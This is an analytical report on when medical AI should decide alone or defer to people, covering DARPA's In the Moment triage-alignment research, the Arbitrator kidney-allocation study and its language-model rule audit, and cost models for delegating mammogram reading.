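In the Moment (ITM), a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tries to fit an AI's values to those of a particular expert, whereas the lung score applies one set of weights to every patient. ITM researchers measure how a military medic sets priorities among casualties, steer a language model towards the same priorities, and test whether the medic then trusts it and would delegate to it. The programme covers only the early part of a value-weighted deferral policy, which is to elicit people's values and build them into software. It has no rule that sends some casualties to the AI and others to a medic.

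In its 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, DARPA asked for software that could make triage decisions without human oversight. The call concerned "difficult" decisions, where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. Developers can't score an AI's accuracy on such decisions, so DARPA looked for another reason to trust it. It hypothesized that people would be more willing to delegate to an AI that shares the attributes behind their own decisions.

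### The four attributes

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating a victim before the attacker.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
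- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

Other ITM researchers have used different lists of attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) includes the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible, which is not among the four above. The choice matters because researchers can match an AI to a medic only on the attributes they measure.

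### From a medic's answers to an alignment score

Cohn and colleagues, most of whom work for the ITM contractor Soar Technology, measure attributes with "probes". Each probe is a short triage scenario that forces a hard choice and is meant to bring out one attribute. They then represent the medic's answers as a probability distribution, which shows both the medic's usual preference and how much it varies between situations. The AI answers probes too, and the researchers compare the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

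JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p and q are the probabilities that the medic and the AI give to each kind of answer, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a medic treats the victim before the attacker in 80% of probes. An AI that does so in 50% of them has a divergence of 0.07 from the medic, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

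A score of this kind compares overall tendencies, so it can miss disagreement about particular patients. If the medic and the AI each favour the victim in half of the probes, their divergence is 0 even if they choose differently every time. An auditor would also want to know how often the two agree on individual cases.

The number of probes also limits precision. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the answers into a continuous curve. Smoothing makes the curves comparable but adds no information about the medic. For someone who favours the victim half the time, the standard error of the observed share is about 16 percentage points with 10 probes and 8 points with 40.

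### How the model is steered

Early work on steering, such as *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), tested whether models could follow a high or low setting of an attribute. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a more precise method, developed at the ITM contractor Kitware. Guided by five similar examples, a language model gives its reasoning about each available action, then scores the action from 0 to 1 on every attribute. A separate formula selects the action whose scores are closest to the target profile by Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

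In the invented example below, a medic can first treat either a victim from another unit or an attacker from the medic's own unit.

| First patient | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from target (0.8, 0.2) | Distance from target (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Attacker | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The first target sets merit at 0.8 and affiliation at 0.2, so the formula picks the victim. The second target swaps the two values, so the formula picks the attacker. If the two values always add up to 1, the choice switches from the victim to the attacker when merit falls below about 0.46.

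This design suits an audit because the language model scores the actions without access to the target, so an auditor with the stored scores can recompute the choice under anyone else's profile. But plain distance gives every attribute equal importance, which is itself a value judgment. It also has no separate term for injury severity, so severity counts only if it is one of the attributes or affects the model's scores. Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, and these tests provide little evidence of its accuracy in triage.

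Steering a model towards a value can override medical need. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treats the thief first. When prompted to give high weight to moral desert, the model treats the other person first because they have more "moral merit".

### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and report results for up to 64 of them. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by an AI steered towards a similar profile, an AI steered towards a very different one, and an unsteered baseline. Participants rated their trust in each decision-maker without seeing any effect on patients.

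The aligned AI matched its target significantly better than the baseline on each of the four attributes and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The result held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

Alignment also weakly predicted trust. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI was matched on one attribute and 0.23 when it was matched on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Showing people the most and least similar profiles probably made the relationship look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, where mismatches are milder. DARPA's goal for the second phase was an intraclass correlation of 0.5 between alignment and trust. That statistic is normally no higher than the ordinary correlation on the same data, so these results look far short of the goal.

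The delegation result was more impressive. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI to the baseline by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%, although the slides don't give the size of a unit. Those who delegated chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, which matches the second-phase target in DARPA's table.

These figures come from presentation slides. DARPA did not allow the evaluation contractor to build the systems it was testing, which is a useful safeguard, but staff of Kitware and of the team that measured the attributes helped write the slides. The title of a later journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), points to relationships in the same direction, but the exact sizes given here are from the slides.

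### What a forced choice leaves out

The 85% figure comes from medics choosing between two AI systems, with no option to keep the decision themselves, so it does not show that they would delegate 85% of their decisions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic account in which people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose a medic's confidence, on a ten-point scale, is 3 in the baseline AI, 4 in the aligned AI and 8 in their own judgment. That medic would pick the aligned AI in every forced choice but would delegate nothing if they could keep the decision.

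This may also explain how an 85% preference can coexist with a weak correlation with trust. A forced choice records which system someone prefers, however slight the preference.

Kitware's two accounts differ on what DARPA's targets measure. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes them as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, rising from 60% to 85%. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes them as how often triage professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline, which matches the definition in DARPA's call. Kitware also says that the first phase increased willingness to delegate, but neither account gives the experimental data behind the claim.

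DARPA's original design would have partly fixed this. It included decisions by an experienced human and hid the source of each decision, so evaluators could see whether participants preferred human or AI decisions. The slides include no such comparison. A better test for a deferral policy would also let participants keep each case instead of delegating it, with keeping it taking a realistic amount of their time.

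The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with ITM's methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants decided whether they trusted a "medic" enough to delegate, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this keeps prejudice against AI from affecting the answers, but it leaves open whether they would knowingly delegate to an AI. Dstl had published no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

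### Do elicited values predict behaviour in virtual reality?

People may answer a written dilemma differently from how they act when casualties are in front of them. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* describes an experiment in which participants made utilitarian choices in a virtual version of the trolley problem but non-utilitarian ones when they read the same dilemma as text. If the same is true of medics, an AI could match their questionnaire answers and still depart from what they would do in the field.

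McVay and colleagues tested whether the attribute assessments predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual mass-casualty scene. They report effects on treatment order, evacuation decisions, patient tagging, proximity and responses to a threat. This is better evidence than a second set of written probes, because both the setting and the form of the response changed. But the slides give no effect sizes, so a reader can't tell whether merit focus changes who is treated first in half of cases or in one in fifty. The test also doesn't show that the AI behaves like the medic in that setting, because it examined only the medic's own behaviour.

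### Willingness to delegate and better decisions

None of these results shows that patients would fare better, and trust is a poor substitute for that evidence. In an earlier pilot, Shortland, Cohn and colleagues recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training and found that alignment also increased their trust. These civilians had little basis for judging whether the triage was medically sound, so their trust probably reflected agreement with the priorities more than the quality of the care.

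The choice of test cases adds to the problem, because ITM selects dilemmas on which experts disagree. Suppose 100 triage decisions include 10 such dilemmas and 90 that depend on reading injuries correctly. The aligned AI agrees with the medic on 9 dilemmas but gets 9 of the other decisions wrong. The baseline agrees on only 5 dilemmas but gets just 4 of the others wrong. A test on the dilemmas alone favours the aligned AI by 9 to 5. Over all 100 decisions, however, the aligned AI makes 10 that the medic would reject or that are medically wrong, while the baseline makes 9. Steering may not harm medical accuracy, but the trust and delegation results can't rule out that it does.

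Trust can also do harm when the AI is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that trust consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted an AI's recommendations, but that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If an AI's priorities feel familiar, medics could therefore find its medical errors harder to catch.

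DARPA is right that outcomes can't determine whether a victim deserves treatment before an attacker, but we can still measure how many people die under each policy. Kitware already uses physiology software to generate simulated patients with different injuries, so it seems feasible, at least in simulation, to compare preventable deaths under the aligned AI, the baseline and the medics. The comparison would also show how many more people die when triage follows a medic's values.

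An attribute score, such as a merit focus of 0.8, is a position on a scale, not a value weight. It does not show how much extra risk to the attacker the medic would accept to treat the victim first. Probes could measure this by varying the injuries. If a medic switches to the attacker only when delay is three times as dangerous for the attacker as for the victim, the medic is giving the victim's risk three times the weight of the attacker's. Other people could then dispute that weight directly.

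### Whose values should govern?

DARPA argues for matching an AI to an individual mainly on grounds of responsibility. Its example is the commander of a combat support hospital, a senior surgeon who would probably answer for every decision there, including an autonomous system's. DARPA reasons that this commander will let an AI act alone only if it closely matches the commander's own judgment. It also objects to values that developers fix in advance, as in self-driving cars, because rules of engagement and a commander's intent can change quickly. Adams and colleagues add that training on average preferences leaves out people who differ from the average.

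These are good reasons for giving a commander control over the system, but they don't establish that all of the commander's preferences should govern it. Affiliation focus is the clearest case. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. Using unit membership to choose between two equally urgent patients might be defensible, though many people would prefer a coin toss. Letting it outrank a more serious injury would conflict with the rule, however accurately the AI reproduced the commander's wishes. Medics may already have such preferences, and measuring them helps by making them visible. But software can apply one person's bias to every casualty in a hospital, and keep doing so after that person has left.

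An institution can set values that are consistent between hospitals, open to legal review and independent of who is on duty, but it has to decide in advance, often knowing less about the situation than the medic. Patients also have a claim to set the values, because they bear the consequences. A wounded soldier usually can't complete a survey, but armed forces could ask soldiers and civilians beforehand, as OPTN asked volunteers about donor lungs. They might also ask whether people want delegation at all. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a European survey of patients with life-threatening heart disease, found that participants largely rejected leaving treatment decisions to algorithms.

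The best arrangement probably differs by attribute. Whether to search for more casualties or stay depends on the terrain, the threat and how many people are missing, so there is strong reason to defer to the medic's judgment, within limits on the risks a medic may take. Merit and affiliation concern whose life comes first, and the medic has no special authority to decide that. An institution could consult potential patients, set the permitted range of weights for those two attributes (including zero), and leave the other attributes to each medic.

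## Kidney offers: an AI that decides, defers or departs from past practice

The Arbitrator, a research system for donated kidneys, has a rule for passing some cases to a person, which the military programme lacked. For each kidney from a deceased donor, it recommends either working down the national waiting list or leaving the list to find a recipient faster, and it defers to a person when it can't determine which is better. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested the system on the records of 21,574 past kidneys. They also had a language model compare the system's rules with medical research and flag those where past practice looked wrong. The study states its value weight, so readers can work out which values would support the resulting policy.

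### Leaving the list

Kidneys, like lungs, are offered first to patients at the top of a ranked list. Hospitals often decline, and the kidney deteriorates while the offers continue. In 2023, 27.9% of kidneys recovered for transplant went unused, according to minutes of the OPTN kidney committee's August meeting (OPTN, 2025).

If a procurement organisation expects that working through the list will take too long, it may skip ahead and offer the kidney to a hospital it thinks will accept. That hospital can then give the kidney to any of its patients. This out-of-sequence placement may prevent a kidney from being wasted, but people higher on the list lose their turn, and their hospitals may never learn that a kidney was available.

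Out-of-sequence kidney allocation has grown quickly. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants from deceased donors. The median switch to out-of-sequence allocation came at position 466 on the list in 2020 and position 29 in 2024. In 38% of the out-of-sequence transplants from 2020 to 2024, the donor's other kidney had been placed in sequence, at a median position of 9. Because the two kidneys share a donor's age and medical history, many of the kidneys allocated out of sequence were probably not unusually hard to place, although damage to one kidney could explain some cases.

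In the same pairs, recipients of the out-of-sequence kidney had private insurance more often than recipients of the other kidney (29% against 23%). Among those already on dialysis, the out-of-sequence recipients had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for the other group.

Most such placements also break the rules. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* cites federal advice that an exception for organs at risk of going to waste gives authority to transplant centres, not procurement organisations. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), a position paper on the same practice in heart allocation, calls the trigger "opaque and subjective" and suggests that machine learning could set it.

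OPTN's kidney committee has been drafting a human-written trigger for faster placement. Under the August 2025 version of its proposal, a kidney would qualify if the donor met two clinical criteria (such as more than five years of high blood pressure) or if the kidney had already spent six hours in cold storage. One member argued that using the kidney should at some point count for more than equity, and that the committee had to decide where that point was. In the Arbitrator, a single number called β sets that point.

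### From β to a recommendation

The Arbitrator's models estimate the probability p that a hospital will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. They use only information about the donor and the kidney, such as age, medical history, blood tests and biopsy results, and not how the offers are going.

Two mistakes are possible. If the system sends out of sequence a kidney that would have found an early taker, people lose their place for nothing, and this costs β. If it keeps a hard-to-place kidney on the list, the kidney may go to waste, and this costs 1. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the kidney should stay on the list when

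p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

This is the usual threshold formula with the weight on the other error. If the missed case is a hard-to-place kidney left on the list, β is 1/w, where w is the value weight. Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which treats leaving such a kidney on the list as twice as bad as an unfair bypass and sets the threshold at two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would then leave the list, even though most kidneys like it would have been accepted early.

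The system acts on a confidence interval as well as an estimate of p. It uses two models that people can read as rules. CART is a single decision tree that sorts every kidney into exactly one group. SparseRF is a set of 80 rules that the researchers extracted from a random forest, a much larger collection of trees. For each group or rule, the researchers calculated the share of matching kidneys in a separate validation set that had early takers, and a 99% confidence interval for that share.

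A model recommends keeping a kidney in sequence only if the whole interval for the early acceptance rate lies above the threshold, and leaving the list only if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the model abstains. Suppose 75 of 100 matching kidneys were accepted early. The interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84, which includes the threshold of two thirds, so the model abstains. With 750 out of 1,000, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 0.71–0.78 and the model recommends staying in sequence.

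When several SparseRF rules match a kidney, the system takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among them, so they must all support the same action. The Arbitrator then combines the two models. It acts if they agree, or if one makes a recommendation while the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they recommend opposite actions. These examples from the study use β = 0.5:

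| Kidney | CART interval | SparseRF interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high-risk donor, heavy scarring, damaged blood vessels | 0.03–0.07 | 0.02–0.06 | Leave the list |
| Low-risk donor, little scarring, no biopsy | 0.92–0.94 | 0.89–0.93 | Stay in sequence |
| Low-risk donor, poor kidney function on blood tests, high sodium | 0.56–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 | Stay in sequence, on SparseRF alone |
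| Low-risk donor, better function, some scarring | 0.49–0.71 | No matching rule | Defer |

The interval describes the average for a group, not the outcome for one kidney. In the group of 1,000, the system estimates with confidence that about three quarters will be accepted early, but it keeps the other quarter on the list as well. It defers when the data are too sparse or too close to the threshold. Its rule includes neither the reviewer's accuracy nor the cost of the reviewer's time, so a deferral doesn't show that a person would do better.

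### What the system did with past kidneys

The records cover 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to June 2025, leaving out the years that the pandemic disrupted most. Pollack and colleagues used 70% of donors to build the models, 15% to calculate the intervals and 15% for the final test. They kept both kidneys from a donor in the same part, so no donor had one kidney used to build the models and the other used to test them.

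The Arbitrator decided on 93.5% of the test kidneys and deferred on 6.5% (1,393 kidneys). Both models abstained on 1,043 of these and recommended opposite actions on the other 350. Deferral was most common for kidneys of middling quality, which a doctor might also hesitate over.

The researchers used XGBoost, a more accurate model whose reasoning is hard to read, in place of a human expert to review the deferred kidneys. The study therefore tested a combination of three models and provides no evidence about human–AI teams. Procurement staff would also have information that the models lack, such as which surgeon is willing to consider a difficult kidney that evening.

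XGBoost alone did better than the Arbitrator, with an average weighted error of 0.131 per kidney compared with 0.143. It left fewer hard-to-place kidneys on the list and wrongly removed fewer of the others, so at these settings no value of β would make the Arbitrator the better predictor. Pollack and colleagues accept the Arbitrator's higher error because people can inspect its rules before using them. That is a reasonable trade, but its benefit depends on whether inspection catches errors.

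Human reviewers could not have closed much of that gap, because most of the loss was in cases the system kept. If experts had decided all 1,393 deferred kidneys perfectly and at no cost, the Arbitrator's average loss would have fallen only to about 0.130, roughly what XGBoost achieved without experts.

Some of those cases were poor ones to keep. Where only CART made a recommendation, the Arbitrator was right 56.5% of the time, while XGBoost was right 70.4% of the time on the kidneys that the Arbitrator deferred. The researchers also tried a stricter version that acts only when both rule-based models agree. It defers 20.6% of kidneys and lowers the average penalty to 0.135. This requires 3,060 extra reviews and saves about 0.055 per extra review, on a scale where leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list has a penalty of 1. The stricter version is therefore worthwhile if the penalty assigned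 to a review is below 0.055 and the reviewer is as good as XGBoost.

### Whose weight is 0.5?

The study does not elicit β from anyone. The main text describes it as a "tunable" cost. The appendix says only that the researchers chose in advance to report results for seven values between 0.1 and 9, and it gives no survey, panel or published estimate to support 0.5. Pollack and colleagues leave elicitation to future work and suggest studying how clinicians and procurement staff respond to the rules. They don't mention asking patients, who gain or lose a kidney depending on the value chosen for β.

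Patients might choose a higher number. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* cites research in which patients' top priority for allocating kidneys was equity, including waiting time and medical urgency. This suggests that they would object strongly to unfair bypass, but it doesn't provide a value of β.

An auditor can still ask how far β could move before the policy became worse than doing nothing. The study gives the counts needed to answer this for kidneys with a Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) below 85%. KDPI is a risk score from 0% to 100%, where lower is better, and the researchers treat kidneys in this group as ones that someone ought to accept. At β = 0.5, XGBoost correctly flagged 3,300 of the group's 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly flagged 1,870 of the other 13,612.

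If every kidney stayed in sequence, the weighted loss would be 4,944. XGBoost's flags leave 1,644 hard-to-place kidneys on the list and add 1,870 unfair bypasses, for a loss of 1,644 + 1,870β. Its loss is therefore lower while β is below 3,300/1,870, or about 1.76. Sending every kidney out of sequence would cost 13,612β, which is lower than the loss from XGBoost's flags only if β is below 0.14. The study reports neither break-even weight, and the losses in this table are likewise simple arithmetic on its counts:

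| β | XGBoost's flags | Every kidney in sequence | Every kidney out of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,831 | 4,944 | 1,361 |
| 0.5 | 2,579 | 4,944 | 6,806 |
| 1 | 3,514 | 4,944 | 13,612 |
| 2 | 5,384 | 4,944 | 27,224 |

Someone who thinks an unfair bypass is as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list could therefore accept these flags, although the researchers built them for a weight half as large. If they think an unfair bypass is twice as bad, they should reject these flags, but they could lower the threshold to one third so that the model flags fewer kidneys. The break-even weight therefore applies only to this set of flags, not to the model.

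Better prediction makes a policy acceptable to people with a wider range of values. With KDPI as the only predictor and the same threshold, the system would flag 2,815 hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly flag 2,981 others. Its break-even β would be 0.94, so people who weigh the two errors equally would prefer to leave every kidney in sequence.

The Arbitrator's break-even is harder to establish because the study doesn't report how many low-KDPI kidneys it wrongly flagged. Its error rates across all the test kidneys imply a break-even of about 2.3. This is higher than 1.76 partly because the full test set includes the worst kidneys, which are easy to recognise.

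All these figures rest on the doubtful assumption that β measures a constant harm. A kidney that jumps from position 30 to position 40 bypasses far fewer people than one that jumps to position 3,000, but both count as the same harm, β. It also matters who receives the kidney, since Yu, Husain and colleagues found that the practice favours people with better insurance and less time on dialysis. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that their system decides whether a kidney should leave the list, not where it should go. Until someone designs that step, people asked to choose β can't know how much unfairness it has to represent.

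### Would the flagged kidneys have been saved?

The break-even figures also assume that leaving the list helps. The study can't test this because it records what happened to kidneys that stayed in sequence, not what would have happened if they had left the list.

Being hard to place is only a proxy for being discarded. Pollack and colleagues support this proxy with two findings. By position 100 on the list, hospitals had accepted 92% of the low-KDPI kidneys they would ever accept. Across all kidneys, the probability of discard was 20% at the start of the list and 58% for those still not accepted at position 100. The proxy therefore identifies kidneys at much higher risk, but a large share of them are not discarded. In the test set, hospitals eventually accepted about a fifth of the hard-to-place kidneys in sequence.

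A stricter test counts only the 2,738 low-KDPI kidneys in the test set that procurement organisations discarded. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them and the Arbitrator flagged 1,920, or 70.1%. From the Arbitrator's results, Pollack and colleagues project that the system could have targeted about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. They call these kidneys "potentially saved", but flagging a kidney does not guarantee that faster placement would rescue it. At β = 0.5, XGBoost's 1,870 wrongful bypasses carry the same weight as 935 lost kidneys, so faster placement would have to rescue at least 935 of the 2,079 flagged kidneys, or 45%, to offset the unfairness.

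Nobody has shown that faster placement would keep so many kidneys from going unused. OPTN points out that the share of unused kidneys rose along with out-of-sequence placement, but this is weak evidence of failure, because procurement organisations were also recovering kidneys from a changing pool of donors. Yu, Husain and colleagues compared the two kidneys from each donor and found no significant difference in how long the transplants or the patients survived. Their comparison includes only kidneys that were transplanted, so it can't show how many would otherwise have gone unused. A trial that randomly assigned flagged kidneys to faster placement or to the ordinary list would test this directly.

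### What the historical records leave out

To learn how kidneys fare on the ordinary list, the study removed 16,056 kidneys, about 10% of those in its records, because their donors' files contained codes for out-of-sequence placement. But these are the cases in which staff had made the decision that the Arbitrator is supposed to make. This creates a selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether these kidneys would have been accepted early if offered in sequence. The exclusion also rules out a comparison with current practice, because the test set contains almost none of the cases where staff placed kidneys out of sequence.

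Some out-of-sequence placements probably remained in the data. The researchers excluded kidneys under four codes, but OPTN's list has a fifth, code 799, "Other (specify)". Yu, Husain and colleagues searched the free text attached to that code and found more than a million additional skipped offers between 2020 and 2024, about 7% of all those they identified.

The labels also involve some guesswork. Acceptance records identify the donor but not which kidney was accepted. For 23% of donors, exactly one acceptance occurred within the first 100 positions, so the study had to label the kidneys by convention. For example, if surgeons eventually transplanted both kidneys, the study counts both as accepted early. An auditor could repeat the analysis without these donors to see whether the results change.

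A more serious problem is that the researchers split the data randomly by donor, so the models were trained and tested on the same years. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The threshold at β = 0.5 is 66.7%, so a typical kidney belonged on the list in the first period but not in the second. A random split can't show whether the rules would have kept working through that change. The models do use the year of donation, but this creates rules that can never apply again, such as one that sends certain kidneys out of sequence only if their donors died in 2019 or earlier.

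A stronger test would build the system on data up to 2024 and evaluate it on the 12,998 kidneys from the first half of 2025. It would also show whether the rules still work under the new KDPI formula OPTN introduced in October 2024. A cut-off at a KDPI of 43.5% may select different kidneys under the new formula.

The system could also change the behaviour it predicts. One member of the kidney committee said that his hospital gets 70% to 80% of its kidney transplants from out-of-sequence offers. If the Arbitrator sent more kidneys out of sequence, other hospitals might decline ordinary offers and wait for these. Early acceptance would then fall, and a retrained model would send even more kidneys out of sequence. Only a prospective study could detect such a cycle.

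Even simple rules are hard to audit without good records. OPTN's data committee objected that the proposed six-hour rule "would not be auditable", because staff make many offers by telephone and the system can't reliably show how long a kidney had been cold at the time. The kidney committee discussed requiring an electronic offer each time, but one member feared this would slow placement and waste more kidneys. The Arbitrator avoids the timing problem by using donor information alone, but an auditor would still need the time and destination of every offer to check whether staff followed its advice.

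### A language model checks the rules

A system that predicts past decisions well may repeat bad ones. Pollack and colleagues therefore also checked the rules behind the Arbitrator's recommendations, which was feasible because there are only 113. They asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 to find 10 to 20 relevant papers and give each rule one of three verdicts: keep it (decide), refer it to a doctor (defer), or consider the opposite action (deviate).

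The agent chose 18 papers and two guidance documents. It kept 62 rules, referred 43 and proposed reversing eight. Under a hypothetical policy that applied these verdicts, 17,471 of the 20,181 resolved kidneys, or 86.6%, would remain eligible for automation. This figure is the share of kidneys that pass the check and doesn't measure whether the recommendations are correct. It can include kidneys whose recommendation the agent reversed, because the policy lets the system act on the opposite recommendation without a doctor's review.

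All eight reversals would return kidneys to the ordinary list. Six concern creatinine, which rises in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. In one pair of otherwise similar groups, kidneys with creatinine up to 1.675 mg/dL stay on the ordinary list and those with higher levels leave it. The agent cited recent studies in which kidneys with acute injury, a common and sometimes reversible cause of high creatinine, lasted about as long after transplant as others. If that holds for these kidneys, hospitals have been turning down good organs, and a model trained on their decisions has learned the same mistake. An accuracy test on historical data could not reveal this, so the idea behind the check is sound.

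However, the recommended remedy doesn't follow from the studies, because they measure how well a kidney works after transplant, while the models predict whether hospitals will *accept* it. For one of the eight rules, the interval for the probability of early acceptance runs from 0.07 to 0.32. Even at the upper limit, keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected loss of 0.68 (a 68% chance of a loss of 1), while sending it out of sequence has an expected loss of 0.16 (a 32% chance of a loss of 0.5). Unless hospitals become more willing to accept these kidneys, reversing the rule would leave more good ones waiting on a list where nobody takes them. Pollack and colleagues recognise that the reversal works only if the research holds up and clinicians act on it. The findings make a better case for persuading hospitals to accept these kidneys than for changing how they are offered. The studies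 also followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, which may have been healthier than the ones they declined.

The agent was not an independent auditor either, because the system's builders wrote its instructions, encouraged it to be permissive in keeping and reversing rules, and told it to prioritize creatinine. The six creatinine findings are therefore less of a discovery than they appear. The builders set no search terms and no standard for rating evidence. The agent wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and a few referrals, then sorted most of the other rules by type. It generally kept rules that leave kidneys in sequence and questioned those that take them out of sequence, unless the kidney was clearly poor. This made it much better able to catch unfair bypass than rules that let usable kidneys go to waste, and that imbalance is itself a value judgment.

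Pollack and colleagues call the check a proof of concept and say that it needs clinical review. Transplant doctors could begin by judging the same 113 rules without seeing the agent's verdicts. Researchers could also plant rules with known faults, such as a reversed action or a cut-off with no medical basis, and count how many the agent catches and how many sound rules it rejects. Repeating the exercise with new searches would show whether the verdicts depend on which papers the agent happens to find. Some of the existing rules could also serve as tests. A few depend on whether the donor was in California, and another uses a height below 65 cm, which probably indicates that the donor was a baby. A useful auditor would flag such correlations without being told where to look, though Pollack and colleagues say that separating them from real medical causes remains an open problem.

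## Breast screening: when AI reads alone and when radiologists do

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular breast X-rays, called mammograms. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading in Norway, where a consensus or arbitration step usually follows if either reader finds something suspicious. Women whose mammograms still look suspicious are recalled for more tests. Double reading improves accuracy, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads alone.

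AI can take on part of breast screening in three ways. It can clear the scans it scores as low risk, so that no radiologist reads them. It can set the number of readers, assigning one radiologist to most scans and two to the riskiest. Or it can decide the scans it confidently rates as low or high risk and refer the uncertain ones to radiologists. The first and third are deferral policies, because the AI decides some cases alone. The second only allocates radiologists' time, since a radiologist still reads every scan.

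The kidney study used only past records. In breast screening, researchers have also tested such policies on women as they came for their scans, including in a large randomised trial.

### A cost model for delegating mammograms

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares three strategies for an American healthcare organisation that wants to minimise its costs: a radiologist reads every mammogram, the AI reads every mammogram, or the AI delegates some to a radiologist. Under delegation, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score, clears the woman if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise passes the scan to a radiologist, whose decision is final.

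The model has four costs. The AI costs $4.47 per mammogram in the main estimates, and a radiologist's reading, R, costs $167.04. Follow-up tests, F, cost between $1,224 and $2,612. A missed cancer, M, costs $756,156 or $1,157,866. The radiologist's sensitivity, s, is 85.6%, and the false-positive rate, f, is 9.5%.

These terms determine the threshold. For a woman whose probability of cancer is p, clearing her costs pM on average. Sending her to the radiologist costs R + psF + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF, so the AI should send her when

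p ≥ (R + fF) / (s(M − F) + fF).

The table applies the model's equations to different values of M. It uses the midpoint follow-up cost ($1,918), the accuracy of the best algorithm that Ahsen and colleagues tested, and their assumption that risk scores follow bell curves. Costs are per woman screened.

| Cost of a missed cancer | Send to radiologist if the chance of cancer is at least | Radiologist alone | Delegation | AI alone |
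|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,616 | 1 in 180 | $365 | $82 | $96 |
| $756,156 | 1 in 1,850 | $489 | $370 | $590 |
| $1,157,866 | 1 in 2,830 | $563 | $474 | $757 |
| $10 million | 1 in 24,500 | $2,178 | $2,174 | $1,614 |

Delegation is cheapest at both of the published figures. Above about $6 million, the AI alone becomes cheapest because it can avoid most misses by recalling more than half of all women. At $10 million, it would recall 69% of healthy women. Placing a higher value on finding cancer can therefore mean less human involvement, as in the worked example at the start of this report. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found a similar shift. AI-assisted reading was most cost-effective when a year of healthy life was valued at less than 30,000 Singapore dollars, and AI alone became more attractive above 35,000 to 40,000.

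Ahsen and colleagues also tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms and 18 algorithms from a public competition. With a cheap AI and the lower cost for a missed cancer, delegating with the best algorithm cost $343.69 per woman, against $497.92 for radiologists alone. With a more expensive AI and the higher cost for a missed cancer, delegating cost $456.53, against $553.10, and it saved money with only the four best algorithms. The paper reports savings of 30.1% and 17.5%, although the first pair of figures gives 31.0%. Because both costs changed at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missed-cancer cost. The savings are probably overstated, because the researchers searched for the best thresholds on the same cases they used to calculate the savings, and each sample had only about 32 cancers.

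The larger problem is that M is the organisation's cost of being sued, so a missed cancer that never leads to a claim costs nothing in this model. Ahsen and colleagues define M as an *expected* cost, allowing for the chance that the woman sues and wins, but the figures they use are average payments on claims. If only one missed cancer in ten led to the average payment, M would be $75,616, as in the first row. Reading no mammograms and missing every cancer would then cost $96 per woman, compared with $365 for radiologists to read them all. Reading nothing remains cheaper than radiologists alone until M reaches about $323,000, or 43% of the average payment.

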